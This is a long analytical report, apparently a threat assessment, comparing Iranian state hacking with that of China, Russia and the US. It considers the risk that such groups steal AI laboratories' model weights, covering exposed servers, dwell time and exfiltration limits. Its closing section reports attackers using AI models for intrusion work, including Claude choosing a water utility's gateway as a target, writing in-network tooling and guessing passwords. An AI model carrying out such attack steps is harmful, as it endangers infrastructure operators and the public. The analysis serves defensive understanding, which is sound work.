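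### The verdict on work after entry

Iranian groups show more skill after entry than in their exploits. Their best intrusions fit the top of OC3 on RAND's scale, and UNC1860's backdoors would fit in an OC4 operation. They can stay in a poorly monitored network for more than a year, cross several internal boundaries and prepare for being evicted. Much of this takes patience and competent engineering rather than rare technical knowledge, which a thief with months to work may not need.

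Iranian hackers would have less time against a hardened target. Hardware keys would have blocked the stolen passwords that let Lemon Sandstorm in, and an outage like those UNC1549 caused would probably have ended the intrusion. A good Iranian team that got a backdoor onto one laptop could still plausibly reach office systems and shared drives before anyone noticed. Its chance of then reaching a separate core with its own accounts and copying terabytes from it seems well below 50%. That chance would depend mostly on how long the team could avoid discovery.

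## Secrecy: operational security lapses and detection

Security staff may detect an intrusion by noticing a strange login on the victim's network, and outside researchers sometimes come across the servers that attackers use to send commands and store stolen files. Iranian groups have stayed hidden for long periods in poorly monitored networks, but several have left their own servers open to anyone who looked. If a theft is slow, someone could find the server and warn the victim while the attackers are still copying files.

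### Servers left open

In May 2020 IBM researchers found a server to which an Iranian group was uploading videos and stolen files. A basic configuration mistake let anyone read more than 40 gigabytes of the group's data. *New research exposes Iranian threat group operations* (Wikoff and Emerson) links the server to a group that overlaps with APT35. The server was reachable for three days, according to *Iran-linked APT35 accidentally exposed 40 GB associated with their operations* (Paganini, 2020).

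Some of the videos were apparently training material on how to copy contacts, photographs and cloud files from an email account. In others, an operator copied the contents of personal accounts belonging to a US Navy member and a Greek naval officer. The operator deleted warnings about suspicious logins to hide the intrusions from the victims. IBM notified victims where it could, but the operator already had their data.

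Researchers found at least four more open servers in 2026, from three operations. Two of the servers were MuddyWater's. *Iranian APT Infrastructure in Focus*, by the security company Hunt.io, describes how researchers found the second by searching for servers that held a file with the same hash as a program on the first. Nobody had reported the second server's address before. UNC1549 would have been harder to trace this way because it gives each copy of its later-stage programs a different hash.

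The exposure also revealed MuddyWater's use of criminal malware, which might have led a victim who found nothing else to take the intrusion for ordinary crime. JUMPSEC, another security company, examined an installation script with the same name as one Hunt.io had found, so the two companies were probably looking at the same lapse. JUMPSEC connected MuddyWater to CastleRAT, malware that Russian-speaking criminals supply to others. In *The Water Is So Muddy That You Can’t See Clearly*, the security analyst k3yp0d (2026) reports that MuddyWater's mistakes also exposed its use of a second criminal tool, and that data from the security company SentinelOne was consistent with this.

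Another open server belonged to hackers attacking Oman's government. According to *Iranian-Nexus Operation Against Oman's Government*, Hunt.io's scanner recorded a directory on 8 April with evidence of attempts against at least four Omani public bodies. A second directory, recorded on 10 April, contained logs of commands the hackers had run inside the justice ministry that day, including ones that extracted 26,596 user records. Anyone who read the first directory immediately could have told Omani officials which address to block. Hunt.io published its account no earlier than 24 April. The company saw similarities to several Iranian groups but found nothing that identified a specific one.

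The last server held files from the attack on Los Angeles County's transit authority. It was open from 28 April until at least 26 May, according to Hunt.io's *Ababil of Minab Exposed*, named after the persona that claimed the attack. As a precaution, the operators redirected visitors who requested a non-existent page to the FBI's website. But they left a record of the commands they had typed, and folders labelled with the names of victims that Gambit Security had withheld from its report. The commands included file transfers from a server that had earlier hosted a fake support site aimed at Israeli soldiers. This supports Gambit's attribution to an MOIS group, though Hunt.io did not independently verify it.

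Hunt.io found just over one gigabyte of the transit authority's data on the open server, while Gambit says the hackers took at least 700 gigabytes. If Gambit is right, an open server can reveal the operators but contain only a tiny part of what they stole.

The count leaves out an open server in Iran described in *Iranian Botnet Exposed via Open Directory*. Its operator acted for financial or personal reasons, not on orders from the state.

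### Reused keys and written records

Operators can also reveal themselves by setting up every server in the same way. A remotely managed server identifies itself with a digital key, which should normally be unique. If an operator copies one prepared system onto several servers, they may all present the same key, and anyone scanning the internet can link them.

*Track APT34-Like Infrastructure Before It Strikes* describes a cluster of APT34-like servers that Hunt.io followed between November 2024 and April 2025. Five of the servers shared a key. A web address imitating an Iraqi academic organisation had pointed to one of the five before moving to a sixth server, which returned a fake error page. Other researchers had already linked the page's format to APT34. The operators also registered random-looking web addresses through the same firm and invented British companies to go with them. One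 address appeared in search results as both a marketing agency and a science company.

The servers were not distributing malware, so defenders had a chance to block them before an attack began. The link to APT34 depends on resemblance, though Fokker and Fernández Provecho attribute the servers to the group without that caveat. They also reasonably take the months of preparation as a sign of discipline, but the operators' routine made their servers easy to recognise as well as saving them work.

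Someone published APT35's records on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in September and October 2025, according to El Economista's *Antes de los misiles vino el hackeo* (2026), though Fokker and Fernández Provecho date the leak to December. The files include spreadsheets listing web addresses, rented European servers and cryptocurrency payments. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* describes payments made through resellers in Cyprus, the Netherlands and Central Europe, in amounts small enough to avoid attention from compliance departments.

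APT35 carefully hid its purchases from outsiders but kept internal records that connected them. The leaked records also tied the group to Moses Staff, a persona that some researchers had treated as separate. The leak included the source code of several tools, which should help defenders detect them. An insider or a rival intelligence service could have leaked such files from a more careful organisation, so the leak is weaker evidence of carelessness than an open server.

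Hackers who use an American company's AI model also risk exposure, because the company may be able to examine what they type. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Iranian organisations, including the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, had used AI to spread messages aligned with the IRGC, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran used Claude to target US Navy, Israeli individuals*. Propagandists have less need to hide than hackers do, so their exposure is very weak evidence of how hackers would behave.

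### Which discoveries came in time

| Lapse | What the hackers had already done | When outsiders saw it | Value to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT35's open server | Emptied personal accounts | May 2020 | Attribution, and notice to victims after the theft |
| Shared keys and address patterns | No theft observed | November 2024 to April 2025 | Warning beforehand |
| APT35's leaked records | Four years of intrusions | Late 2025 | Attribution afterwards, and source code |
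| MuddyWater's two open servers | Collected tools and files on at least one target | February 2026 | Attribution, and addresses to block |
| Open server used against Oman | Broken into the justice ministry, perhaps before the first sighting | 8 and 10 April 2026 | A possible warning, but the public account came too late for the stolen records |
| Open server with Los Angeles data | Taken database backups dated 9 to 15 March | 28 April 2026 | More victims identified, but nothing in time for the transit authority |

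Only the shared keys gave a clear warning before any known theft. Researchers may also warn victims privately, so public report dates could make defenders look slower than they were. The delay can still be long. Oasis Security identified the scanning campaign it linked to MuddyWater in early February 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *이란 배후 해킹 세력, 전 세계 1만2000개 IP 정찰 후 침투*, but did not describe it publicly until April, when the hackers already had the Egyptian aviation organisation's records.

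A laboratory can't count on a warning from someone who finds the attackers' open server, because that person must also understand the files and reach the right person at the laboratory before the theft ends. Open servers have mostly helped investigators establish who was responsible.

### Carelessness or indifference

Iranian groups may leave servers open because exposure does them little harm. Operators in Tehran are unlikely to be arrested while they stay there, and rented servers are cheap to replace. *Itg18*, by Wikoff, Emerson and Gao, reports that the group IBM had exposed in 2020 kept leaving stolen data on open servers the following year. IBM alone had seen almost two terabytes of compressed data on the group's open servers since 2018, and in the first part of 2021 it identified more than 60 servers used for phishing.

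MuddyWater also kept operating after researchers exposed its servers in early March 2026. VPNCentral's *MuddyWater turns to Russian malware-as-a-service in new ChainShell campaign* reports new installers on 11 March, updated malware on 16 March and a new malicious document on 20 March. The group has little reason to put more effort into secrecy if its targets keep opening its documents.

If these groups are careless because they are indifferent to exposure, the same operators might be much more careful in an operation that their superiors considered important. That is plausible for the choice of tools and servers, but less so for open directories, because closing one takes minutes and leaving it open can expose an operation that is still running. Indifference better explains why groups continue after exposure than why they make the mistake. A team that has worked carelessly for years would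 also have to learn new habits during its most difficult operation.

Russian state hackers have made similar mistakes. Ctrl-Alt-Intel published a report on a major security blunder by the Russian group Fancy Bear 12 days after its report on MuddyWater. An open server is therefore not enough evidence to rank a country below the leading powers.

### The groups that stayed hidden

A list of lapses includes only groups that made them, so the most careful Iranian team might not appear in any public report. Some of the known teams are much more careful than MuddyWater. Researchers who scan the internet for ordinary control servers may not find UNC1860's silent backdoors. UNC1549 disguises its traffic as normal use of large cloud services, and Fokker and Fernández Provecho report that the group hid its malware so well that security products' detection rates fell almost to zero. Staff can still notice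 what a group does with an account, even if antivirus programs rarely detect its malware.

UNC1860 may also depend on less careful partners. Cisco Talos, which calls the group ShroudedSnooper, considers it very likely that the group gains access to networks and hands it to other teams for espionage or destructive attacks. If UNC1860 gave a team with MuddyWater's habits undetected access to a laboratory, that team's mistakes could expose both groups.

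Infy, also called Prince of Persia, is the best example of an Iranian group that avoided attention for a long time. The Hacker News' *Infy Hackers Resume Operations with New C2 Servers* (2026) traces its quiet work against selected individuals back to 2004, while Fokker and Fernández Provecho date it to at least 2007. But its usual targets, such as dissidents, rarely have a security team watching their computers, so its long record is weak evidence that it could go undetected in a laboratory's network.

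Infy was also much less hidden from specialists. The security company SafeBreach saw the group stop maintaining its control servers on 8 January 2026, the day Iran shut down the internet during protests, and saw new servers appear on 26 January, a day before the government relaxed the restrictions. The timing strengthened the case that the state was behind the group.

After being exposed, Infy replaced its control servers and, according to Fokker and Fernández Provecho, apparently tried to infect the people investigating it. Palmer (2026) reports in *Iranian Hacking Group Found Hosting C2 Infrastructure in the US* that researchers still found the group again, this time using control servers in the United States. American servers may make the traffic look less suspicious to American victims, but they are also within reach of American courts. Lemon Sandstorm, by contrast, avoided using servers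 in the United States.

Figures on dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and discovery, would be a better test than individual cases. Cisco Talos writes that state hackers from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran often stay hidden for a considerable period, but its summary of 2025 gives no dwell time for any of the four countries. A median for Iran would leave out undiscovered intrusions, making the groups look easier to catch than they are. It would also include organisations that hardly monitor their networks, and so could overstate how long the groups stay hidden in hardened targets. This second effect could be large, since Lemon Sandstorm spent nearly two years inside one operator.

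### Why noise costs a weight thief more

An email thief gains from the first message copied, and a single attachment may be worth the effort. If the victim discovers the intrusion after an hour, the thief keeps everything copied by then. The operator in IBM's videos could tolerate being exposed later because the data had already left the victims' accounts.

Destructive attackers need to stay hidden only until they control enough machines to act. After that, they often want publicity, and a persona such as Handala exists to attract it.

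Hackers stealing a model's weights need to stay hidden until almost all the files have been copied out, because part of a model is of little use without the rest. The parts also have to come from the same version, so if the laboratory cuts the connection halfway through and later replaces the model, the hackers may have to start again. Limits on outgoing data make it harder to stay hidden because they prolong the transfer. The hackers also have to hide the server that receives the files. If they left its directory open to the public, a laboratory's model files would attract researchers much faster than ministry records would.

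An Iranian group that stole model weights might also fail to secure them. APT35 left almost two terabytes of stolen data, roughly the size of a frontier model, where strangers could download it. If a group stored stolen weights the same way, other countries might obtain them too.

Stealing research secrets is more like stealing email, because a thief who has read a document keeps what it revealed even if the laboratory locks the account soon afterwards. The hackers' poor operational security therefore hinders the theft of a laboratory's ideas much less than the theft of its model weights.

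### Whether they could stay hidden long enough

Iranian groups differ most in secrecy. The secrecy of MuddyWater and APT35 usually fits OC2 or OC3 on RAND's scale, because a competent criminal gang could avoid most of their mistakes. UNC1860 meets a clearly higher standard, as does some of UNC1549's work. Either group could probably hide for months in a network that nobody watched closely.

A hardened target is much more likely to detect an intruder's mistakes. None of the cases here shows an Iranian group staying hidden while it moved terabytes out of a closely monitored network, and most groups' habits suggest that they would make a mistake during a long transfer. The best team would have a better chance of staying hidden, especially if it worked alone and the transfer took days rather than months. The laboratory would have to catch any mistake through its own monitoring, because outside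 researchers have usually found Iranian servers too late to prevent a theft.

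## Comparison with China, Russia and the United States

Most known Iranian hacking reaches about OC3 on RAND's scale. Applying the same four tests to China, Russia and the United States gives an idea of how far that falls short of the best work and when the gap matters. The gap may hardly matter against a careless victim.

### Published rankings and their reasons

Anderson and Sadjadpour wrote in 2018 that Iran's offensive capabilities were relatively unsophisticated compared with those of China, Russia and the United States, and that observers generally saw Iran as a third-tier cyber power. They attributed this partly to a late start and too little investment. Iran's simple methods still did great financial damage because victims such as Saudi oil companies and American banks were poorly prepared. The late start should matter less now, since Iranian state hackers have almost twice as many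 years of experience as they had in 2018.

*Iran* (2025), a report by the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, ranked Iran similarly. The committee oversees Britain's intelligence agencies and sees classified evidence. It concluded that Iran lacked the sophisticated cyber capability of Russia and China, and that its espionage overall, including its use of human agents, was narrower in scope and more opportunistic. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, told the committee that Iran steals much less intellectual property than China and is much less able to turn it into a scientific or economic advantage. The intellectual property Iran most wants is defence technology, because weapons help the regime to survive.

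The committee took evidence from August 2021 to August 2023, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Press Notice* (2025), so its judgement could not take account of the current war or of UNC1549's recent break-ins at defence companies. The judgement is also not fully independent of the earlier ranking, because the committee cites Anderson and Sadjadpour's study when it compares Iran with Israel and the United States.

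The British government ranked countries by threat, which combines capability with intent, so Iran could come below Russia partly because it wants less from Britain. But the committee also compared capability separately and heard from people who read secret intelligence, which makes its report better evidence than most public rankings.

### The case that Iran is underrated

Some informed observers think Iran is stronger than it looks. Lord Beamish, who chairs the committee, called its intelligence services "ferociously well-resourced with significant areas of asymmetric strength", according to the BBC's *UK faces rising and unpredictable threat from Iran, report warns*. This is hard to reconcile with underinvestment, although a well-funded service can still spend little on finding software flaws.

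Philip Ingram, a former colonel in British military intelligence, thinks Iran's apparent lack of sophistication often reflects tolerance of risk and a preference for speed and impact over stealth (quoted in *Iran*, an article for corporate security managers; O'Flaherty 2025). This is a good explanation of attacks that destroy data, where speed matters more than secrecy, but not of espionage. MuddyWater and APT35 left stolen files on open servers, though they had every reason to keep them private. Two other practitioners in the same article also consider Iran dangerous but think it lacks the scale or technical level of Russia and China.

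SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape* attributes Iran's strength to the access it already has. A group that stays in a network can collect information now, wait for new orders, pass its access to another team or disrupt the victim later. In one intrusion, the attackers abused a legitimate feature of SysAid, a product for managing IT support. Because they already had access, they did not need a flaw in it. Counting zero-days would miss this ability. Including it raises the estimate of Iran's skill but hardly changes its rank, since China also builds up access for later use. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, seeking lasting access to water systems, while Iranian and Russian attackers more often tried to produce immediate effects there.

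The best reason to rate Iran higher is its recruitment of human sources. In 2012 and 2013 Monica Witt, a former US Air Force counter-intelligence officer, attended conferences in Iran that the IRGC used for recruitment. She revealed a classified intelligence programme and the identity of an American officer, and is believed to have defected, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told the committee that Iran also cultivates students and junior staff who don't have access to secrets yet but may later.

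RAND's OC4 includes this kind of human intelligence work. A patient recruiter could be more useful against a laboratory than another backdoor, because an employee with legitimate access is already inside many of its defences. Witt is only one case, though, and she had left the Air Force before she went to the conferences. The public record doesn't establish whether any of the junior recruits reached a sensitive post.

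Fokker and Fernández Provecho rank Iran among the most active and adaptive states. A much larger survey supports the claim about activity. In *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract information from 1,509 public reports on hacking campaigns between 2014 and 2023. They counted 232 attacks from China, 229 from Russia and 125 from Iran, which came third. These are counts of reported campaigns, so a crude phishing wave adds as much to the total as the theft of an aircraft design.

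### Who has new flaws, and who can replace them

China's lead in zero-days, visible in Google's count for 2025, has lasted nearly a decade. How Chinese groups obtain them may matter more than how many they have. Charrier and colleagues write that only the best-resourced groups used to have zero-days, and that those groups did not share them. More and more Chinese groups now exploit the same flaw around the time it is disclosed, which suggests somebody develops exploits and distributes them. Iranian groups are known to share access to victims, but there is no comparable evidence that they share new exploits.

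Chinese hackers may have used a 2025 campaign to find more such flaws. They used malware called BRICKSTORM to go after technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code and internal development documents. Flaws are much easier to find in a product's source code than in the finished program, and hackers who find them can then attack the manufacturer's customers. Charrier and colleagues present this as a possible use of the stolen material and name no flaw that came from it. The campaign is still the most relevant Chinese one for AI laboratories, which are also technology companies that keep their most valuable work in files.

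Russia's best-documented user of zero-days is Fancy Bear, or APT28, which works for Russian intelligence. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues link 22 of its 64 recorded campaigns (34%) to a zero-day, compared with 13.5% of all the campaigns they studied. Some Russian hackers work for profit at some times and for intelligence purposes at others. Google linked one such group to two zero-days in 2024 and suspects that it, or a closely related cluster, used another in 2025.

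The ten-year study breaks down zero-day use by hacking group and by victim country, but not by attacking country, so it gives no overall figure for Iran. It lists some of the campaigns that the researchers checked by hand, including five by groups usually linked to Iran. Four of these involved no zero-day, and there is no information on the fifth. Fancy Bear used a zero-day in two of its five listed campaigns. If Iranian groups used zero-days as often as Fancy Bear does overall, there would still be about a 19% chance of seeing none in four campaigns (0.656^4 ≈ 0.19). The sample is consistent with Iran rarely using zero-days, but is much too small to establish it.

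American capability is visible mainly through Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's centrifuges. Stuxnet combined several zero-days in one operation, the ability that RAND's experts associated with states. It set back the nuclear programme by more than a year, according to Anderson and Sadjadpour.

In 2012 malware called Wiper destroyed data across Iran's oil industry. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it highly likely that Wiper helped Iran to develop attacks of its own, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament. Iranian hackers learned quickly from Wiper, which was simple enough to copy. They could not copy Stuxnet, the more complex malware also used against Iran, and no publicly known Iranian attack since has resembled it.

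### Getting past the login

Iran is close to Russia in skill at deception. The Russian group Fancy Bear used phishing to break into the Democratic Party's systems during the 2016 American election, and stole data from Emmanuel Macron's French presidential campaign the following year. Anderson and Sadjadpour described the 2016 methods as basic. Iran used the same kind of method to steal documents from the Trump campaign in 2024. The stolen material had much less political effect, but that is almost no evidence about the hackers' skill.

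Unlike Iran, the leading states have also attacked the systems that victims rely on to distinguish genuine logins and programs from false ones. In 2023 hackers based in China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which mail servers accept as proof that a user has already logged in. They forged tokens and opened mailboxes at American government departments. A hardware security key could not have kept them out, because a forged token removes the need to log in. Microsoft could not establish how they had obtained the signing key.

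The SolarWinds operation of 2020, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, also exploited trust, in this case customers' trust in a software supplier. The hackers put a backdoor into updates for SolarWinds' network management software. SolarWinds signed and distributed the updates, so customers who kept the software up to date installed the backdoor themselves. Prompt patching and phishing-resistant login, two of the best defences a hardened target has against Iranian groups, would therefore have done little against either operation.

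Iran's one precedent is the certificates forged through DigiNotar. The idea was as good as the one behind the Microsoft operation, but no known Iranian operation has taken a comparable secret from a company as well defended as Microsoft.

National rankings can mislead, because a poorer state can become very good at one method if it needs the results badly enough. Cisco Talos reports that thousands of North Korean IT workers used stolen identities and AI-generated profiles to get jobs at large American companies. RAND's experts thought that planting a job candidate would rarely work for anyone below OC4, and few people would rank North Korea above Russia as a cyber power. UNC1549 already impersonates employers, but no Iranian programme that places employees on anything like this scale is publicly known.

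### Reaching what the victim has isolated

Stuxnet reached industrial controllers at Natanz that had no direct connection to the internet. The attackers also needed to know how the centrifuges worked, because the malware damaged them by taking over their control systems. This combination of access, engineering and preparation makes Stuxnet about the closest publicly known case to an OC5 operation.

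Russian hackers have also moved from office computers into industrial systems. In 2015 Sandworm, a group connected to Russian intelligence, attacked Ukrainian energy companies and cut power to 230,000 consumers. The natural Iranian comparison is Lemon Sandstorm, which apparently did not enter its victim's industrial network. It may not have tried very hard, so the comparison shows a difference in results more clearly than a difference in ability.

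The hackers behind SolarWinds and the Microsoft key theft mainly wanted to read information, so those operations were closer to stealing research than to sabotage. Neither is a public example of hackers taking terabytes of data from the most heavily protected part of a network. No country has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. China, Russia and the United States have demonstrated more of the steps needed for such a theft than Iran has, but the public record does not show that any of them can complete every step.

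### Length of stay and quality of secrecy

The longest campaign in the ten-year study was ProjectSauron, in which a suspected American group spied on government and research institutions in countries that included Russia and Iran. It lasted 1,766 days, from June 2011 to April 2016. The second longest, at 1,706 days, was Operation Saffron Rose, by an Iranian group called Ajax Security Team. About half of the 235 campaigns with usable dates lasted 137 days or less.

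Campaign duration is decent evidence of persistence, but judging secrecy requires knowing who was looking and how hard. The difference of 60 days in almost five years between Iranian and American campaigns therefore does not show that Iran equals the United States in secrecy. The researchers measured from the earliest known activity in a campaign to the latest, so a group that kept attacking new victims for five years would get the same figure as one that remained undetected inside a single ministry for that long. They also used the 15th of the month when they had no exact date, which alone could account for part of the difference.

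SolarWinds is stronger evidence because the hackers went unnoticed for months even though many of the organisations that installed the backdoor had professional security staff. The hackers actively used only a small part of the access they had gained. Iranian hackers have rarely shown this restraint. MuddyWater scans thousands of systems, and UNC1549 has caused outages while stealing passwords.

Even the leading states get caught. A customer noticed the intrusions that used the stolen signing key before Microsoft did. Stuxnet spread to at least 14 industrial sites in Iran, which gave investigators more chances to find it. The Equation Group, which researchers suspect is tied to the United States, had malware that could hide in a hard drive's built-in software and survive when the disk was erased, but the security company Kaspersky eventually described it publicly. Fancy Bear has left a server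 open, much as Iranian groups do. A state can recover from such mistakes more easily if it has other tools and teams to use.

### The four countries side by side

The table describes the best work that the public record supports, not a typical day's hacking.

| Country | Exploits | Access through people and logins | Work after entry | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The most zero-days of any state, with signs that groups share them | Has forged logins with a stolen signing key | Theft of technology companies' intellectual property, and lasting access to infrastructure | Often hard to detect on edge devices, though customers and researchers have exposed major operations |
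| Russia | Regular zero-days, alongside many old flaws | Strong at phishing and password guessing, and has put a backdoor into trusted software | Has moved from office networks into power systems | Months undetected in SolarWinds, but some careless servers |
| United States | Several zero-days combined in Stuxnet | Very little public evidence | Reached isolated controllers in Stuxnet, with Israel | Probably the best, though Stuxnet and other tools came to light |
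| Iran | Quick use of known flaws, with no zero-day of its own firmly established | Strong at phishing, but not known to have defeated hardware keys | Crosses several boundaries in poorly watched networks, with no confirmed theft from a guarded core | From open servers to the silent backdoors of UNC1860 |

Iran comes closest to the other three countries in the column on people and logins, and is furthest behind on exploits. The "Work after entry" column is harder to judge because intruders who meet little resistance have no reason to use all their skills. The United States would probably do much better on the second test if its record were public.

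### Simple methods in strong hands

In late 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, tried common passwords on the company's accounts until one worked. It opened an old test account that had no second login step. The account's permissions gave them a way into Microsoft's corporate email, including senior executives' mailboxes, and they were still there in January 2024. They later used secrets from the emails to get into some of Microsoft's source code.

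MuddyWater also guesses passwords, a method well within OC2. Microsoft is hardened by most standards, but the test account was not, and the hackers needed only one such account. An Iranian group could plausibly have guessed the password too, and perhaps taken the next step as well. A laboratory is therefore more likely to lose staff email to Iranian hackers than its general standard of security would suggest.

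The ten-year study found no zero-day in 42 of Fancy Bear's 64 campaigns. Cisco Talos likewise found that many Russian operations in 2025 relied on old, unpatched flaws, and that attacks on Ukraine often used malware that anyone can obtain. States have good reason to use such methods, since guessing a password takes almost no resources and doesn't point to a particular attacker.

Simple methods therefore don't show that a state is weak. The leading states stand out for what they can do when those methods fail. Suppose two states both begin an attack on the same organisation with phishing, guessed passwords and known flaws. If these fail, one state has a 10% chance of getting in by a harder method and the other has a 70% chance. The figures are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend much on their exact values.

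| Target | Chance that simple methods work | State with the 10% fallback gets in | State with the 70% fallback gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Hardened target | 10% | 19% | 73% |

The two states differ by 54 percentage points against the hardened target but by only 12 against the ordinary company, where someone who studied a few dozen break-ins might not notice the difference. Most of Iran's known victims were more like the ordinary company, so its success against them is compatible with either a strong or a weak fallback. The lack of Iranian zero-days and Lemon Sandstorm's failures after its victim began to watch for it are better evidence, because they concern what happened when the easy routes closed, and they suggest that Iran's fallback is weak.

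The calculation also slightly overstates the stronger state's chances, since hardening should make the more difficult methods less likely to work too. It covers only initial access, though, and a state with better exploits would gain a further advantage at each boundary inside the network.

### What the public record leaves out

Public evidence is weakest for the United States. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues found 62 Chinese attacks on American targets over ten years and two in the other direction, which is not a credible measure of American espionage against China. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency showed that the United States and its partners had collected billions of Iranian telephone and internet records. According to Anderson and Sadjadpour, a Canadian spying operation in Iran once encountered a French one in the same network. Little about these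 operations would have become public without a leak.

Part of the reason is that many of the security companies that write the reports are based in the United States or allied countries, as are most of their customers. They see attacks on those customers and have commercial and sometimes patriotic reasons to expose the attacks. Kaspersky, a Russian company, is one of the main sources in the ten-year study and published well-known accounts of the Equation Group and ProjectSauron. A survey without Kaspersky's reports would include almost no American hacking.

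The counts are also incomplete. The language model missed about a fifth of the hacking groups named in a hand-checked sample, and community collections held only 74 usable reports for 2023, compared with 207 for 2020. The study's finding that zero-day use has declined since 2018 may partly reflect this thinner coverage, because Google's zero-day totals have been higher since 2021 than before.

One of the study's calculations also counts a flaw as a zero-day if its public entry appeared during a campaign. The BioTime flaws that Lemon Sandstorm used would qualify under that rule, although they were probably already public when the group began using them. An Iranian total calculated this way would therefore probably be too high.

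Attribution adds uncertainty to all these comparisons. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) examined the 152 groups in MITRE ATT&CK and found that only 52 (34.2%) had a technique that no other catalogued group used. A deceptive file or a common Windows tool can match dozens of groups. Software is more distinctive, and 73% of the ATT&CK groups had a program of their own, but in Malpedia's larger collection only 24% did. Even after the researchers combined both catalogues and added exploited flaws and further techniques from the original reports, 64% of groups had nothing unique.

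Some of the apparent uniqueness may also disappear as more reports come out, because a technique can look unique until someone records another group using it. Well-known groups have long profiles because they attract many reports, while a quarter of the groups in MITRE ATT&CK have seven or fewer recorded techniques. Analysts could therefore credit the work of a careful, unnamed Iranian team to someone else or leave it unattributed.

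This is a smaller problem for the operations that matter most here, because investigators also use evidence from servers, the choice of targets, the hackers' mistakes and sometimes secret intelligence. Governments have formally blamed Russia for SolarWinds, for example. The problem is larger for totals such as Iran's 125 attacks, where many of the attributions rest on a single company's judgement of a resemblance.

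Public reports probably miss more of the other three states' work than of Iran's. Hackers who are seldom caught look weaker in public than they are, and Israeli and American companies have studied Iranian groups closely for years. A fuller record would therefore be more likely to show Iran further behind the other three than closer to them. The British committee's witnesses could see some of what public reports miss, and they still placed Iran below Russia and China. But their evidence ended in 2023, and a small Iranian team with better exploits could have been working since then without changing any of the totals.

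## What could change the assessment: AI models, bought tools, allies and war

The comparison with China, Russia and the United States is based on past operations, so it could quickly become outdated. AI models could help Iranian hackers on all four tests. The hackers could also buy exploits or ready-made access, or get tools from Russia or China. The war could weaken their teams or improve their skills.

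### What Iranian groups have done with AI

In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers, whose operators had used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and develop hacking scripts. Later reports describe at least four other Iranian groups using AI. The cases in the table come from Sabin, Cybersecurity Dive, Fokker and Fernández Provecho, and Ynet, which summarises a Google report of September 2026.

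| Group | Reported use of AI | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| CyberAv3ngers | Research and scripts in 2024, and software for switching between AI models in 2026 | Any part in the attacks on refrigeration systems |
| MuddyWater | Four malware variants for a campaign in January 2026 | That the group could not have written them unaided |
| APT42 | Research on targets, phishing messages, attack infrastructure, and attempts to reverse-engineer software licensing | That the reverse engineering worked |
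| Ababil of Minab | Improving a script that listed and deleted databases at Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking company | That AI helped the group to break in |
| RedKitten | Attacks on Iranian groups that document the state's crackdown on protests | How much the AI contributed |

Most of this is help that any programmer gets from a chatbot. APT42's reverse engineering is the most relevant to a hardened target because, according to Ynet, the group wanted to get around advanced corporate defences. But Ynet describes only attempts, and Google blocked the accounts involved.

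In the strongest American warning about AI, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the NSA, CISA, the FBI and two other agencies describe hackers who use AI to write attack scripts for Siemens industrial controllers and disguise them as monitoring tools. The agencies believe AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time this takes. The security company Anomali, in *Iran / Israel Conflict* (2026), attributes the activity to CyberAv3ngers. That is plausible, since the group attacks controllers from several manufacturers, but the agencies did not name the group or Iran. The hackers also relied on known flaws, weak or default passwords and devices that anyone could reach from the internet, so AI was helping them against easy targets.

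Recorded Future, a security company that has followed CyberAv3ngers for about nine months, published more direct evidence in December. According to Sabin, it found signs that the group had set up LiteLLM, a free tool that gives access to many AI models through one interface. It also saw traffic between servers that probably belong to the group and servers hosting Anthropic's Claude, but the traffic does not show what the operators asked for. Recorded Future has not linked these servers to the European refrigeration attacks or determined whether AI played a role in them.

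AI could certainly have helped with such an attack. The industrial security company Claroty told Sabin that it had used AI to recreate six months of manual research on Danfoss refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. Six months of full-time work is roughly 1,000 hours, so the AI was about 2,000 times faster. Claroty already knew what the research should find, which would have made it easier to ask the right questions and spot wrong answers. A hacker starting from nothing might need days, but that would still save a lot of time for a group whose operators are not refrigeration engineers.

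### Two judgements of how much has changed

Alexander Leslie, an adviser at Recorded Future, told Cybersecurity Dive in September that AI "has not transformed Iran into a fundamentally different cyber power", but he thought it had shortened the distance between intending an attack and carrying it out. In December Paul Nakasone, the former NSA head, told Sabin, "This is a different level, and they are really hitting hard."

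The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Nakasone was describing both what Iranian hackers can do and what they are willing to do, and he spoke after the attacks on hundreds of French shops. The number of attacks can rise tenfold without any single attack becoming harder to stop. Sabin also reports that geopolitics is driving the increase in industrial hacking more than AI is.

For hardened targets, Leslie's judgement fits the evidence better. In every documented Iranian case, AI sped up work that the group or a competent programmer could have done anyway, but did not get hackers past a defence that had previously stopped them. AI can help hackers gain access through people because, as Leslie noted, it lets operators hold long conversations in languages they speak badly. This should lead more people to follow a link, but it does not help a fake login page defeat a hardware key.

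### Known techniques and new flaws

An intrusion at the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico, by an attacker with no known link to Iran, shows both the uses and the limits of AI for an attacker. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, an industrial security company that investigated the case, reports that Claude identified a gateway to the industrial systems as a valuable target without prior instruction about such equipment. Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program for use inside the network and refined it during the intrusion, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). When the attacker then told Claude to attack the gateway, it tried likely passwords and failed because the utility had chosen decent ones. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever saw anything behind the gateway.

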